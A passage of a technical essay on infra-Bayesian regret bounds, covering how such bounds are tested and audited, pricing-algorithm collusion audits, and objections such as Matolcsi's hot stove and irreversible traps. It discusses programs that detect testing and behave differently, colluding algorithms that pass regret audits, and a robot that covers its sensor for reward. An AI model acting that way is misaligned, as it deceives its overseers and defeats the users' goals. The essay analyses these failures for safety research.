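where P ranges over the distributions that the hypothesis allows for x. The agent's largest possible regret under the hypothesis is T·V minus the value of W at the start. (In some classes V itself is NP-hard to compute.) The minimum over P is easy to find if the credal set has few corners, because the sum is linear in P and one of the corners is therefore worst. For action A, the calculation only has to compare success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9.

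Testing is hard because there are so many histories. Two actions and two outcomes give four possibilities per round, so 20 rounds have 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ histories, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a million histories per second would need 13 days for 20 rounds and about 36,500 years for 30. A deterministic program is easier to check because only the outcomes vary, which leaves about a million histories for 20 rounds.

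Much longer horizons are feasible if the policy has little memory. A finite-state policy is in one of m memory states. The current state determines its action probabilities, and each action and outcome move it to a new state. W then depends only on the memory state and the number of rounds left, so the computer can use dynamic programming, filling in a table with m entries per round. For example, the earlier policy that plays A until it has failed ten more times than it has succeeded needs to store only failures minus successes. Over 1,000 rounds that number has at most 1,011 possible values, so the table has about a million entries, whereas the game has about 10⁶⁰² histories. This calculation gives a largest regret of just below 5 under the first hypothesis.

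If the number of memory states stays fixed as the horizon grows, even the question about all horizons is decidable. The adversary then faces a Markov decision process with finitely many states. By standard theory, the policy's worst regret under a hypothesis stays within a constant of cT, where c can be computed by linear programming. Regret therefore either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. This result doesn't apply to the agent that simulates M, because its memory keeps growing.

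If the class of hypotheses is finite, the tester repeats the calculation for each hypothesis. This doesn't work for Kosoy and Pathak's learner, because its class is infinite and it stores a matrix of fractions that changes as it learns.

### Regret in games on graphs

Computer scientists have studied similar questions in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from specifications. Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2015), in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret*, model a controller and its environment as two players who move along the edges of a graph and collect a reward on each edge. They ask whether any controller keeps its regret below a given threshold, that is, whether the specification is satisfiable. Answering this can be harder than checking an existing controller.

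Their regret is also more demanding than robust regret, because it compares the controller with one that knew the environment's strategy in advance. In one of their examples, if the controller turns left, the environment either sends it back with no reward or lets it earn 2 per step forever. If it turns right, the environment either sends it back with an average reward of 1/2 or lets it earn 1 per step forever. The best strategy depends on what the environment may do.

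| Environment's strategy | Controller with the least regret | Its regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | Always turns left | 1 |
| Always the same move in the same place | Turns left once, then right if sent back | 0 |
| A sequence of moves fixed in advance | Always turns left | 1/2 |

By the robust measure, the controller that always turns right has no regret against any environment, because it guarantees 1/2 and no controller can guarantee more. The controller that always turns left can lose 1/2 per step.

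The complexity also depends on how the environment can behave. For long-run average reward against an unrestricted environment, finding the least possible regret is about as hard as finding the best guarantee in an ordinary game of this type. If the environment must always make the same move in the same place, as when a driver doesn't know which roads snow has closed, the threshold question is PSPACE-complete. If the environment's moves form a sequence fixed in advance, the question is undecidable. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015), a survey, describes how limiting the controller's memory makes it decidable. Hunter and colleagues showed that the problem is then NP-complete, so a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

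### How many runs a test needs

Often a tester can run a program but can't analyse it. Suppose the tester knows the hypothesis and simulates one fixed adversary, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each run yields an average reward per round, and the tester takes the mean over n independent runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, this mean is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 99% confidence, the tester therefore needs

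n = ln(200)/(2ε²).

Measuring average regret to within 0.01 therefore takes about 26,500 runs. But over a million rounds, a regret of √T is only 1,000 points, or 0.001 per round. Measuring average regret to within 0.001 takes about 2.6 million runs, or 2.6 trillion rounds. At a million rounds per second, that is a month of computing, and the possible error is still as large as the regret.

Far fewer runs would be enough for the many programs that behave very similarly from run to run, but the tester can't assume that a program is one of them. The same average of 0.001 per round could come from the earlier 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the full million points, and a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing that loss. High-probability bounds are even harder to test. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one run in a million goes badly, the tester needs 4.6 million runs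 without a bad one.

### What a test can refute

A regret bound covers every hypothesis in the class and every adversary, so a single clear failure refutes it. Passing a test is much weaker evidence. For example, suppose a program plays A for the first 40 rounds, then plays A forever if A succeeded at least 30 times and B forever otherwise. Under the hypothesis that A's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.9 and B's is 0.5, its expected regret over a million rounds is as follows:

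| Adversary | Regret |
|---|---|
| Any that keeps A's chance constant | at most about 10 |
| Sets A's chance to 0.9 for 40 rounds, then to 0.4 | about 99,800 |

A tester who tried every constant chance of success would conclude that the program easily meets a bound of √T, which is 1,000 here. A few hundred runs against the adversary that switches would refute that bound. But nobody can try every adversary. Even an adversary limited to 0.4 or 0.9 for A can choose separately after each history, so there are about 2 to the power of 370 billion strategies for 20 rounds. The backward calculation finds the worst of them without listing them, but it requires the program's action probabilities after every history.

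A program might also detect that it is being tested. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise this problem for pricing algorithms and cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests. They also mention Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

Experiments can't even refute a bound that gives a growth rate without its constants. Kosoy and Pathak use a definition of an efficient learner that doesn't specify which polynomial limits the regret. A bound of 1,000·√T allows a program to lose a full point in every round for a million rounds. However long the experiment runs, a larger constant will fit the results. The same is true of a polynomial limit on running time.

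A plot of regret against T can suggest a rate, but it may be the wrong one. If a program's regret is 50√T + 0.001·T, then at a million rounds the first term is 50,000 and the second is 1,000. On a log-log plot, the slope there is about 0.51, close to the 0.5 that a √T rate would give. The linear term becomes the larger one only after 2.5 billion rounds. The need to test programs is therefore another reason to state a bound's constants as numbers.

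### Auditing a program in use

Sometimes the only evidence about a program is a log of what it did. Regulators face this problem with pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Hartline and colleagues propose to audit each seller by its regret. They treat low regret as evidence of competition, because a seller that responds well to the market, including to competitors' prices, isn't colluding.

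They use calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is the most a seller could have gained by consistently replacing some prices with others. In one of their examples, two sellers charge 0.66, except that the first charges 0.30 to buyers it knows have low budgets. No single price would have earned the first seller more, so its regret against the best fixed price is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

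The audit has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The seller's algorithm therefore picks prices at random and logs the probability of each. If it charges a certain price with probability 0.05 and sells 0.6 units, the auditor records 0.6/0.05 = 12 units for that price. The auditor records 0 for that price in rounds when the seller charges a different one. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy.

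With k possible prices up to a maximum of p̄, each charged with probability at least q, the number of rounds sufficient for a target regret r is

2 · ln(2k²/δ) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/q + 1)².

A seller whose regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − δ, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible production cost fails with at least that probability. For ten prices up to 1, q = 0.01, r = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 200 billion rounds, or 2.4 billion if the seller charges all ten prices equally often.

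*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the seller try every price. If the seller never charges a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales at that price consistent with the log. Since demand doesn't rise with price, those sales can't exceed sales at the next lower price the seller did charge.

They also found that uncompetitive prices can pass the audit. In their simulation, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning for a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable competitive equilibrium was 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass whenever the auditor considered 0.3 a plausible cost. An auditor who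 doesn't know an agent's reward function can underestimate any kind of regret in the same way.

A more basic limitation is that we can measure only one run's regret from a log. A seller could toss a coin at the start to decide whether to collude. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the log looks competitive and doesn't show what the collusive algorithm would have done. Hartline and colleagues prove that no estimator can recover an algorithm's expected regret from one run's log, however long it is. The regret criterion limits expected regret, so we cannot establish compliance with it from one log either.

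*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, still favours the audit because it doesn't require access to source code and any seller can satisfy it with a standard algorithm. Lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that recent laws in California and New York are meant to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms. They argue that this conflicts with competitive learning, since in some games sellers with low swap regret inevitably generate information valuable to one another.

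Low regret for each seller also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the market. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider an auction in which bids contain some unexplained noise. If two bidders share their noise, each one's bids look normal, but the highest bid is lower on average and the auctioneer earns less. The two bidders have some regret, but in simulations it was no higher than that of honest bidders with equally noisy bids. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass these two. The argument assumes that the noise in honest bids consists of departures from the best response, which Xu and colleagues consider plausible but haven't proved.

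Auditing robust regret would be easier in one respect, because the benchmark is T·V and the auditor doesn't have to estimate what other actions would have earned. Suppose an agent has played B for 1,000 rounds and succeeded about half the time. Under the second hypothesis in the earlier example, A succeeds at least 60% of the time and V is 0.6. The agent never tried A, so its log is just as likely if that hypothesis is true, in which case its shortfall is about 100. If the program kept its shortfall under that hypothesis below 50 in nearly every run, such a log would be very rare. The log is therefore strong evidence that the program doesn't meet that bound, even though nobody knows how often A would have succeeded.

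An auditor who can query a program learns more than a log shows. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies pricing policies that have stopped learning. An auditor can query these policies to graph how they respond to one another. Two features of this graph correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion. If a policy has few memory states, an auditor could also use queries to obtain the action probabilities for an exact regret check.

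### The first infra-Bayesian agent

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built in May 2026, mentioned earlier for its caution, was the first implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators. Each evaluator has a probability distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan at

λ · (expected reward) + b.

The agent scores each policy in a finite set of candidates by the lowest value that any evaluator gives it, then picks the policy with the highest score. If the agent has probabilities for two hypotheses, it averages their evaluators using those probabilities as weights; otherwise it keeps both sets of evaluators, unweighted.

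The offset keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan. Suppose an evaluator starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 and gives heads a probability of 0.6, and suppose the plan would earn 1 on tails. If the coin lands heads, a Bayesian agent drops the tails branch. The infra-Bayesian agent sets λ to 0.6 and b to 0.4, so the plan's payoff on tails still counts when the agent looks for the worst case. It then rescales the whole list.

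With only one evaluator, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four two-action bandits, where the agent's results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. With a predictor of accuracy p, taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 11 − 10p, so taking one box is better when p is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested planning rather than learning.

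The earlier experiment with safe and risky worlds did involve learning, because the agents didn't know which action gave a reward 70% of the time and which 30%. The 70% action could lose 1,000 in risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with two Bayesian agents. One was greedy and always took the action with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling. The table gives results for a setting where 99% of worlds were risky.

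| Agent | Assumed share of risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, but it didn't need that prior. Its median regret of 9.6 corresponds to playing the dangerous action once.

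These figures are for ordinary regret. The choice of measure matters most in safe worlds, where the agent had the median regret of 39.6 mentioned earlier. The figures imply that runs lasted 100 rounds and that the agent typically played the 30% action 99 times. If the robust hypothesis is that the agent knows which action pays 70% but not whether the world is risky, V is 0.3 and the benchmark over 100 rounds is 30 points. The agent's expected reward was 30.4, so its robust regret was −0.4. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly, but an agent can have linear regret against full knowledge of the world and still meet the robust criterion.

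The results are evidence about the worst-case decision rule and about learning in a very small class at a single short horizon. They provide little evidence about the growth of robust regret or how running time scales with problem size, because the implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which one round doesn't affect the next.

For bandits this small, an exact check may be more informative than more runs. The implementation summarizes past observations by how often it has tried each action and how often that action succeeded. With two actions and 100 rounds, these counts have about 4.6 million possible combinations. If an agent's choices depend only on the counts, dynamic programming can find its largest regret under a given hypothesis across all the adversaries that hypothesis allows.

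## What the bound promises when mistakes can be undone

A regret bound is also a promise about reward. If a hypothesis with value V is true and the program's regret is at most B(T), then

expected total reward ≥ T·V − B(T),

however the adversary uses the freedom that the hypothesis leaves open. If several hypotheses in the class are true, the one with the highest value sets the floor.

Suppose a program orders parts from several suppliers, and each part that arrives is worth 1. One hypothesis is that supplier C fills any order with probability at least 0.8, whatever has happened before. If this is true and regret is at most 300 over 10,000 orders, the program receives at least 7,700 parts on average. This guarantee doesn't require a model of why C fills or misses an order, and it holds even if C is another AI that runs similar code or can predict the program's orders. Kosoy and Pathak mention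 both of these cases.

The floor may still be well below what the program could have earned. For instance, C might fill 95% of orders for loyal customers. A robust bandit can't represent this effect of past orders, because its hypotheses allow the same outcomes in every round, so a program that never becomes a loyal customer can still meet the bound.

### A weak hypothesis gives a weak floor

If the only hypothesis in the class is that anything may happen, V is 0 in the supplier example. Every program then meets the bound, including one that sends all its orders to a bankrupt company.

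Adding stronger hypotheses to the class fixes this. For each supplier, the class could contain the hypotheses that it fills orders with probability at least 0.1, at least 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. If the best supplier's true minimum is 0.83, the floor is 0.8 per order, and the weaker hypotheses don't lower it. But a larger class takes longer to learn and may not have an efficient learner.

Small differences in the strength of a bound can matter. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi considers an agent that loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 and loses a further 1 whenever it plays action Y, which has no benefit. The observation is 0 in rounds whose number is divisible by a perfect square greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and 1 in all other rounds. A foolish policy plays Y for as long as the observations follow this pattern, so in this world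 it plays Y forever.

Suppose the class contains only the hypothesis that every fourth observation is 0. The adversary does the most harm by showing a 1 in all the other rounds, and the agent then loses 7.5 per round. If the adversary instead keeps to the pattern, so that the foolish policy goes on playing Y, the agent loses only about 7.08. The foolish policy therefore has low regret. Under Matolcsi's hypothesis, every ninth observation is 0 as well as every fourth. A sensible agent now loses at most 6.67 per round, while the foolish policy can still lose 7.08. The foolish policy's regret is then at least 0.41 per round, so it no longer meets the bound.

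The second hypothesis doesn't describe the whole pattern, but it is close enough to exclude the foolish policy. In Matolcsi's view, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of hypotheses narrow enough for an agent to handle might similarly come close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet. Whether such a class exists is an open question.

### A low total can include a disastrous stretch

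A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds may mean that the agent loses a thousandth of a point in every round, or that it earns 0 instead of 1 for 1,000 rounds in a row. Failing in 1,000 of a million rounds would be a good record for a spam filter but a terrible one for an autopilot.

Kosoy and Pathak's simpler learner can have such stretches because it may lose a whole block of rounds whenever the average outcome is unfamiliar. In the earlier example with four coordinates, a trillion-round game has blocks of 100 million rounds, and the proof allows for losing up to 230 of them, or 2.3% of all rounds. The better learner can end a block early, but its guarantee also limits only the total loss.

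Giving disasters a very low reward doesn't reduce the number that the simpler learner's bound permits, because the bound grows with the range of the reward. The bound still permits the lowest reward in 2.3% of the rounds, however low that reward is. If the designer knows which actions can cause a disaster, it is safer to remove them from the program's choices or to limit how often the program can take them in a separate specification.

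Because the bound applies to the total, good luck can also offset later losses. If C fills all of the first 5,000 orders, the program is 1,000 parts ahead of the floor. It could then waste that lead and still meet the bound.

### The wrong reward

The bound limits regret with respect to the reward as written. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.7 per round for cleaning and 1 for covering its dust sensor. If its regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, it cleans in at most about 3,300 of them on average. A robot that always cleaned would violate the specification. A tighter bound permits even less cleaning, so it makes a badly chosen reward more dangerous.

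*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as part of the wider problem that people care about things they don't directly observe, such as how many people have malaria. Rewarding each observation with the expected value of whatever lies behind it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the expected value averages over possible worlds, while a regret bound is supposed to hold in the actual one. If a dust reading of zero means a clean room in nine possible worlds out of ten, the reading gets a reward of 0.9, and the robot could have no regret in a world where the room is filthy. Different agents also have different observations, so the method gives no common terms for judging whether two agents want the same thing.

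Kosoy proposes to define the reward on hidden states instead. A designer lists the states that matter, says how they relate to observations, and uses credal sets to describe how they may change. More detailed models of the world can then be translated into these states. The list shouldn't rule out any possible observations, because the world may not fit the categories someone used to express their values.

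Regret has a natural definition even when the agent can't see its rewards, but low regret is then harder to achieve. Suppose a program prescribes one of two malaria drugs to each patient and never learns who recovers. In one possible world only drug A works, and in the other only drug B does. Whatever the program does, it fails at least half of its patients on average in one of the two worlds. This happens even though no prescription affects later patients. The theory of partial monitoring already classifies the possible regret bounds for problems like this one, in which rounds don't affect each other. Kosoy suggests extending it to worlds with changing states. Kosoy and Pathak's learner avoids the difficulty because it can calculate its reward from the outcome it sees.

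*Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?* asks whether an agent could treat human values as part of the unknown environment and let the adversary choose the worst plausible ones. It also asks whether such an agent would want to learn more about those values to limit the adversary's choices. I think the answer depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose action B is worth 0.2 to the user, action A is worth either 1 or −1, and asking which reduces the program's reward by 0.1. If a single hypothesis leaves A's worth open, then V is 0.2 and a program that always plays B without asking has no regret. If each possibility has its own hypothesis, that program loses 0.8 per round when A is worth 1, so low regret requires finding out A's worth.

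### Alignment with a user's values and beliefs

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to define alignment by Criterion A, not by a regret bound. Under this criterion, an AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, according to the user's own beliefs. A rational user would choose such an AI because it does what the user expects to be best.

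Under this criterion, the AI starts from the user's beliefs, even if it could have more accurate ones. It can still reach better decisions than the user if it sees more evidence or can calculate more.

The beliefs matter because an AI with the right values can still go wrong if it starts from very different beliefs. For example, it might come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose creators reward it for harming the user, a hypothesis the user would have rejected. Kosoy calls agreement about values axiological alignment and agreement about beliefs epistemic alignment.

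A program can satisfy either standard and fail the other. The robot that covers its sensor has low regret but doesn't pursue what its user wants. A program can also satisfy Criterion A, which requires a high average under the user's beliefs, and do badly in the actual world if those beliefs are wrong. The two standards agree more closely when the reward is right and every mistake can be undone. Differences in starting beliefs then matter little in the long run, because the agent can learn what it needs.

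### When no hypothesis is true

If every hypothesis in the class is false, the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose that under every hypothesis in the class, some supplier always fills at least 80% of orders, but a strike reduces every supplier to 50%. A program that meets the bound might then adapt well, or it might stop ordering altogether.

A designer can ensure that some hypothesis is true by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but its floor may be worthless, as shown above. The graded hypotheses about suppliers are more useful because, with suppliers at 50%, the "at least 0.5" hypothesis is still true and the floor falls from 0.8 to 0.5 instead of disappearing.

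Even the policy with the best average performance under an agent's prior can fail in a world that the prior leaves out. In another of Matolcsi's examples, action Y again gives a loss of 1 and an observation of 1 gives a loss of 10, and the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. The observations spell out a Morse code message promising 1,000 good rounds if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The agent does so, but the good rounds don't come. A new message apologizes and promises 10,000 good rounds for playing Y until round 10,000, and so on. If the prior favours hypotheses in which these promises are true and contains no other good explanation for the Morse code, the agent keeps obeying for about 18% of its expected lifetime.

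An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior can make the same mistake. This prior is contrived, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses might avoid the problem. Encouragingly, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method behind AIXI, will learn that every second bit of a sequence is 0, however complicated the other bits are. They left open whether it also learns the right probability when those bits are 0 only 80% of the time.

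### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known objection is that an agent can meet an infra-Bayesian regret bound while doing something plainly harmful. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it assumes that everything it can't explain will go as badly as possible. Rain and a stubbed toe fit that assumption. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. Together these are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so they can't be part of a worst case designed to make it touch the stove. The agent has no plan for things going this well, so it might as well touch the stove.

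Suppose touching the stove always loses the agent 1 point, and each day it also receives between 0 and 5 points for reasons it doesn't understand. The true hypothesis covers the stove but not the daily points, so V is 0. A policy that touches the stove whenever its total so far is at least 1 never lets that total fall below 0, so it has no regret against any adversary. If it receives half a point every day, it burns its hand about every second day forever.

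Matolcsi accepts that the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem goes away if the agent also knows a rule that explains most of its good luck. The rule might be that the agent's average loss from everything apart from the stove is at most c, with a separate hypothesis for each of many values of c. But it is hard to choose the period over which to average. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails in a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on how long that life is, and the class may become impossible to learn. Matolcsi's example is a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could only test by spending half its life touching stoves.

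Kosoy first replied that the agent touches the stove to explore. Learning requires experiments, and people who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent has finished exploring. It has burned its hand many times, and a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee that it will stop touching the stove.

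Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. An algorithm like UCB picks a hypothesis that fits its observations and follows that hypothesis's best policy. It wouldn't touch the stove unless doing so would help under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak's learners choose actions in a similarly optimistic way.

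I find this convincing about the algorithms but not about the specification. A regret criterion is meant to let us judge a program acceptable without knowing how it works. If we also need to know that the program resembles UCB, the criterion is not sufficient by itself.

Kosoy also looked for a stronger condition that would exclude the behaviour by requiring the learner to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. If noise gives each day a 1% chance of bringing 5 points, regardless of what the adversary chooses, an agent that never touches the stove earns at least 0.05 points per day on average. The agent that spends every lead on touching it earns almost nothing, so its policy isn't robustly optimal.

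Kosoy soon withdrew this proposal because, as described earlier, a hypothesis and its refinement can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. A weaker version would let the learner converge to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of the true hypothesis. This would not imply low regret, which would have to be required separately. It would also permit too much, such as playing b after every good observation in the earlier example where b carries a penalty of 0.1 and has no known benefit. That policy is robustly optimal for a refinement in which b causes good observations.

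The weaker version might work if the agent knew that its actions don't influence what it observes. But the adversary would then have to act without seeing the state of the world, and perhaps without seeing the agent's random choices. Kosoy expected that hiding those choices would make it hard or impossible to describe situations like Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. A rich enough class always contains some hypothesis under which touching it helps, so the agent can never finish testing. This may justify occasional tests, but it doesn't justify a policy under which the agent burns its hand every second day.

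A designer who knows about the stove can limit how often the program may touch it. But a general ban on actions that are worse whatever the outcome would forbid taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, which is the better choice when the predictor is accurate.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

Sets of probabilities have a long history in philosophy and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes them as a way to avoid some of the problems with exact probabilities. But an agent can use sets of probabilities without judging actions by their worst case. For example, it could average the lowest and highest expected reward of each action. In the two-action example, this gives 0.65 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent would choose A, which guarantees an expected reward of only 0.4.

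Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the worst-case rule follows from a few natural axioms about preferences. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentions a conjecture that similar axioms uniquely determine the rule in infra-Bayesianism, and writes that a proof would do much to settle doubts about the rule.

Matolcsi's wider criticism is that assuming the worst about everything unseen can make real harm look unimportant. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) describes an agent that can create a person and torture them for a hundred years to get a child an ice cream. Matolcsi assumes that the harm of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so it assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this person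 being tortured, and one more makes almost no difference. But it also assumes that quarks contain no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, so the ice cream counts in full.

Suppose the badness of n copies is the square root of n. The first copy adds 1. If there are already a trillion copies, the next one adds 0.0000005, and even a very small pleasure outweighs it. The agent therefore acts as if no event had negative value, which Matolcsi calls the monotonicity principle.

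Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world, makes this assumption for mathematical reasons that may or may not be necessary. Kosoy added that nobody should build a powerful AI on such assumptions at this stage. The later comment calls the principle by far the biggest problem with physicalism and mentions a proposed solution.

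The principle doesn't arise in Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits, because the total there is a plain sum of rewards, so each extra point of harm lowers it by one point, however bad everything else is. But something similar can happen if the reward has a lowest possible value. If the adversary can already push a round's reward down to that value, the agent can do further harm in that round without lowering the worst-case total.

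A commenter on the same post objects that pessimism gives the wrong advice in a world that somebody has deliberately made terrible. Random changes make most things worse because people have arranged most things fairly well, but a meteorite that lands in a minefield may improve it. Similarly, on a test with five choices per question, a student who has learned the wrong answers can score 5%, while random guessing scores 20%. The commenter suggests that the adversary should push results towards what random changes would produce instead of towards the worst possible result.

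That would remove the guarantee against real opponents, who can do more harm than chance. It is also unnecessary in the test example, because the class can include the hypothesis that random guessing scores at least 20%. If that hypothesis is true, a learner that stays at 5% has regret of at least 0.15 per question, so the bound requires it to do better.

Someone who rejects the worst-case rule for making decisions can still want the bound, because it sets a minimum on what the program earns without preventing it from earning more. In the two-action example, the earlier program that gives up on A only once A's failures outnumber its successes by ten also has low regret, and it almost always gets the extra reward when A succeeds 90% of the time.

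## Irreversible mistakes

Every bound so far relies on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. In the following example, it can't. The agent faces two buttons, A and B, and the first one it presses permanently fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 per round. The button that gives 1 is A under hypothesis X and B under hypothesis Y. This is the earlier choice between left and right, except that the agent can also wait.

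Waiting doesn't help, because the agent earns nothing while it waits and sees the same things under X and Y until it presses a button. Its regrets under the two hypotheses therefore still add up to at least T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, however much computing power the agent uses. This means that no class containing both hypotheses has a useful regret bound.

A class without such pairs can be learnable, but it leaves out the worlds in which a surgical robot or a spacecraft can do permanent damage, and those matter most for safety. A designer could instead merge X and Y into one hypothesis that doesn't specify which button is good. If the adversary has to pick the good button before the agent tosses a coin, the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee is T/2. An agent that chooses by coin toss achieves this and so has no regret, even though it has an even chance of earning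 nothing forever.

### Agents that try everything

A more lenient standard compares the agent's performance only with the best it can still achieve. An agent that has pressed the wrong button then counts as optimal, because nothing it does afterwards can change the outcome. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it can still obtain. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs such an agent, called Inq, for bounded planning horizons. Inq is more likely to try an experiment when it expects to learn more from it.

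Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this lenient standard is dangerous. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either brings the event about or eventually loses every recognizable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment never makes near-maximum reward permanently available. A slightly weaker version covers Thompson sampling.

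The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose an agent jumps off a roof three times, with bad results, and never jumps again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the fourth jump. The agent would miss that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies if it stops after four jumps, five jumps or any larger number. If each jump has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 1 in 22,000.

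The theorem covers agents that can't rule out any computable environment. A learner for a narrower class can stop jumping if no hypothesis in the class predicts paradise after the next jump.

When Kosoy published the agenda in 2018, a critic raised a similar worry about the agents it was meant to find. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. If the agent uses Thompson sampling, it acts on this hypothesis in about one learning period out of 20, so it has a 64% chance of starting a war within 20 periods.

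Kosoy replied that people already know enough from earlier, safer exploration to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. A suitable agent would discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy loses value much faster under that hypothesis. The critic didn't object to studying environments where agents gain knowledge before they face danger, but doubted that the real world is one of them. The critic preferred an agent more like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no promise of optimality in each environment. Kosoy worried that such agents would be subject to "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent finds it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell, it will never raise that arm and never learn otherwise. The first scientists to experiment with electricity and magnetism couldn't rule out disaster either.

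The objection succeeds against ordinary Thompson sampling. If two hypotheses differ only about the effects of a war, nothing the agent observes in peacetime changes their relative probabilities. An agent that discards one of them is therefore not learning from evidence, and its designer has in effect removed a hypothesis from the class. Kosoy made a similar point in the same exchange with a two-button example, asking which assumption would rule out X or Y. The critic answered that the agent should keep both and give up on asymptotic optimality.

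### An advisor who avoids traps

An agent can also avoid irreversible mistakes by handing over individual decisions to an advisor who knows which actions are safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for such an agent. Each hypothesis describes both the world, as a Markov decision process, and the advisor's behaviour in it. There are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε.

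The agent uses Thompson sampling with a safety check. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which shrinks as the horizon grows. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, and if the true hypothesis is among those remaining, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the action fails this check, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

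In the two-button example, a sane advisor presses only A under X and only B under Y. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates until the advisor presses one. This takes at most 1/ε rounds on average, which also bounds the agent's regret.

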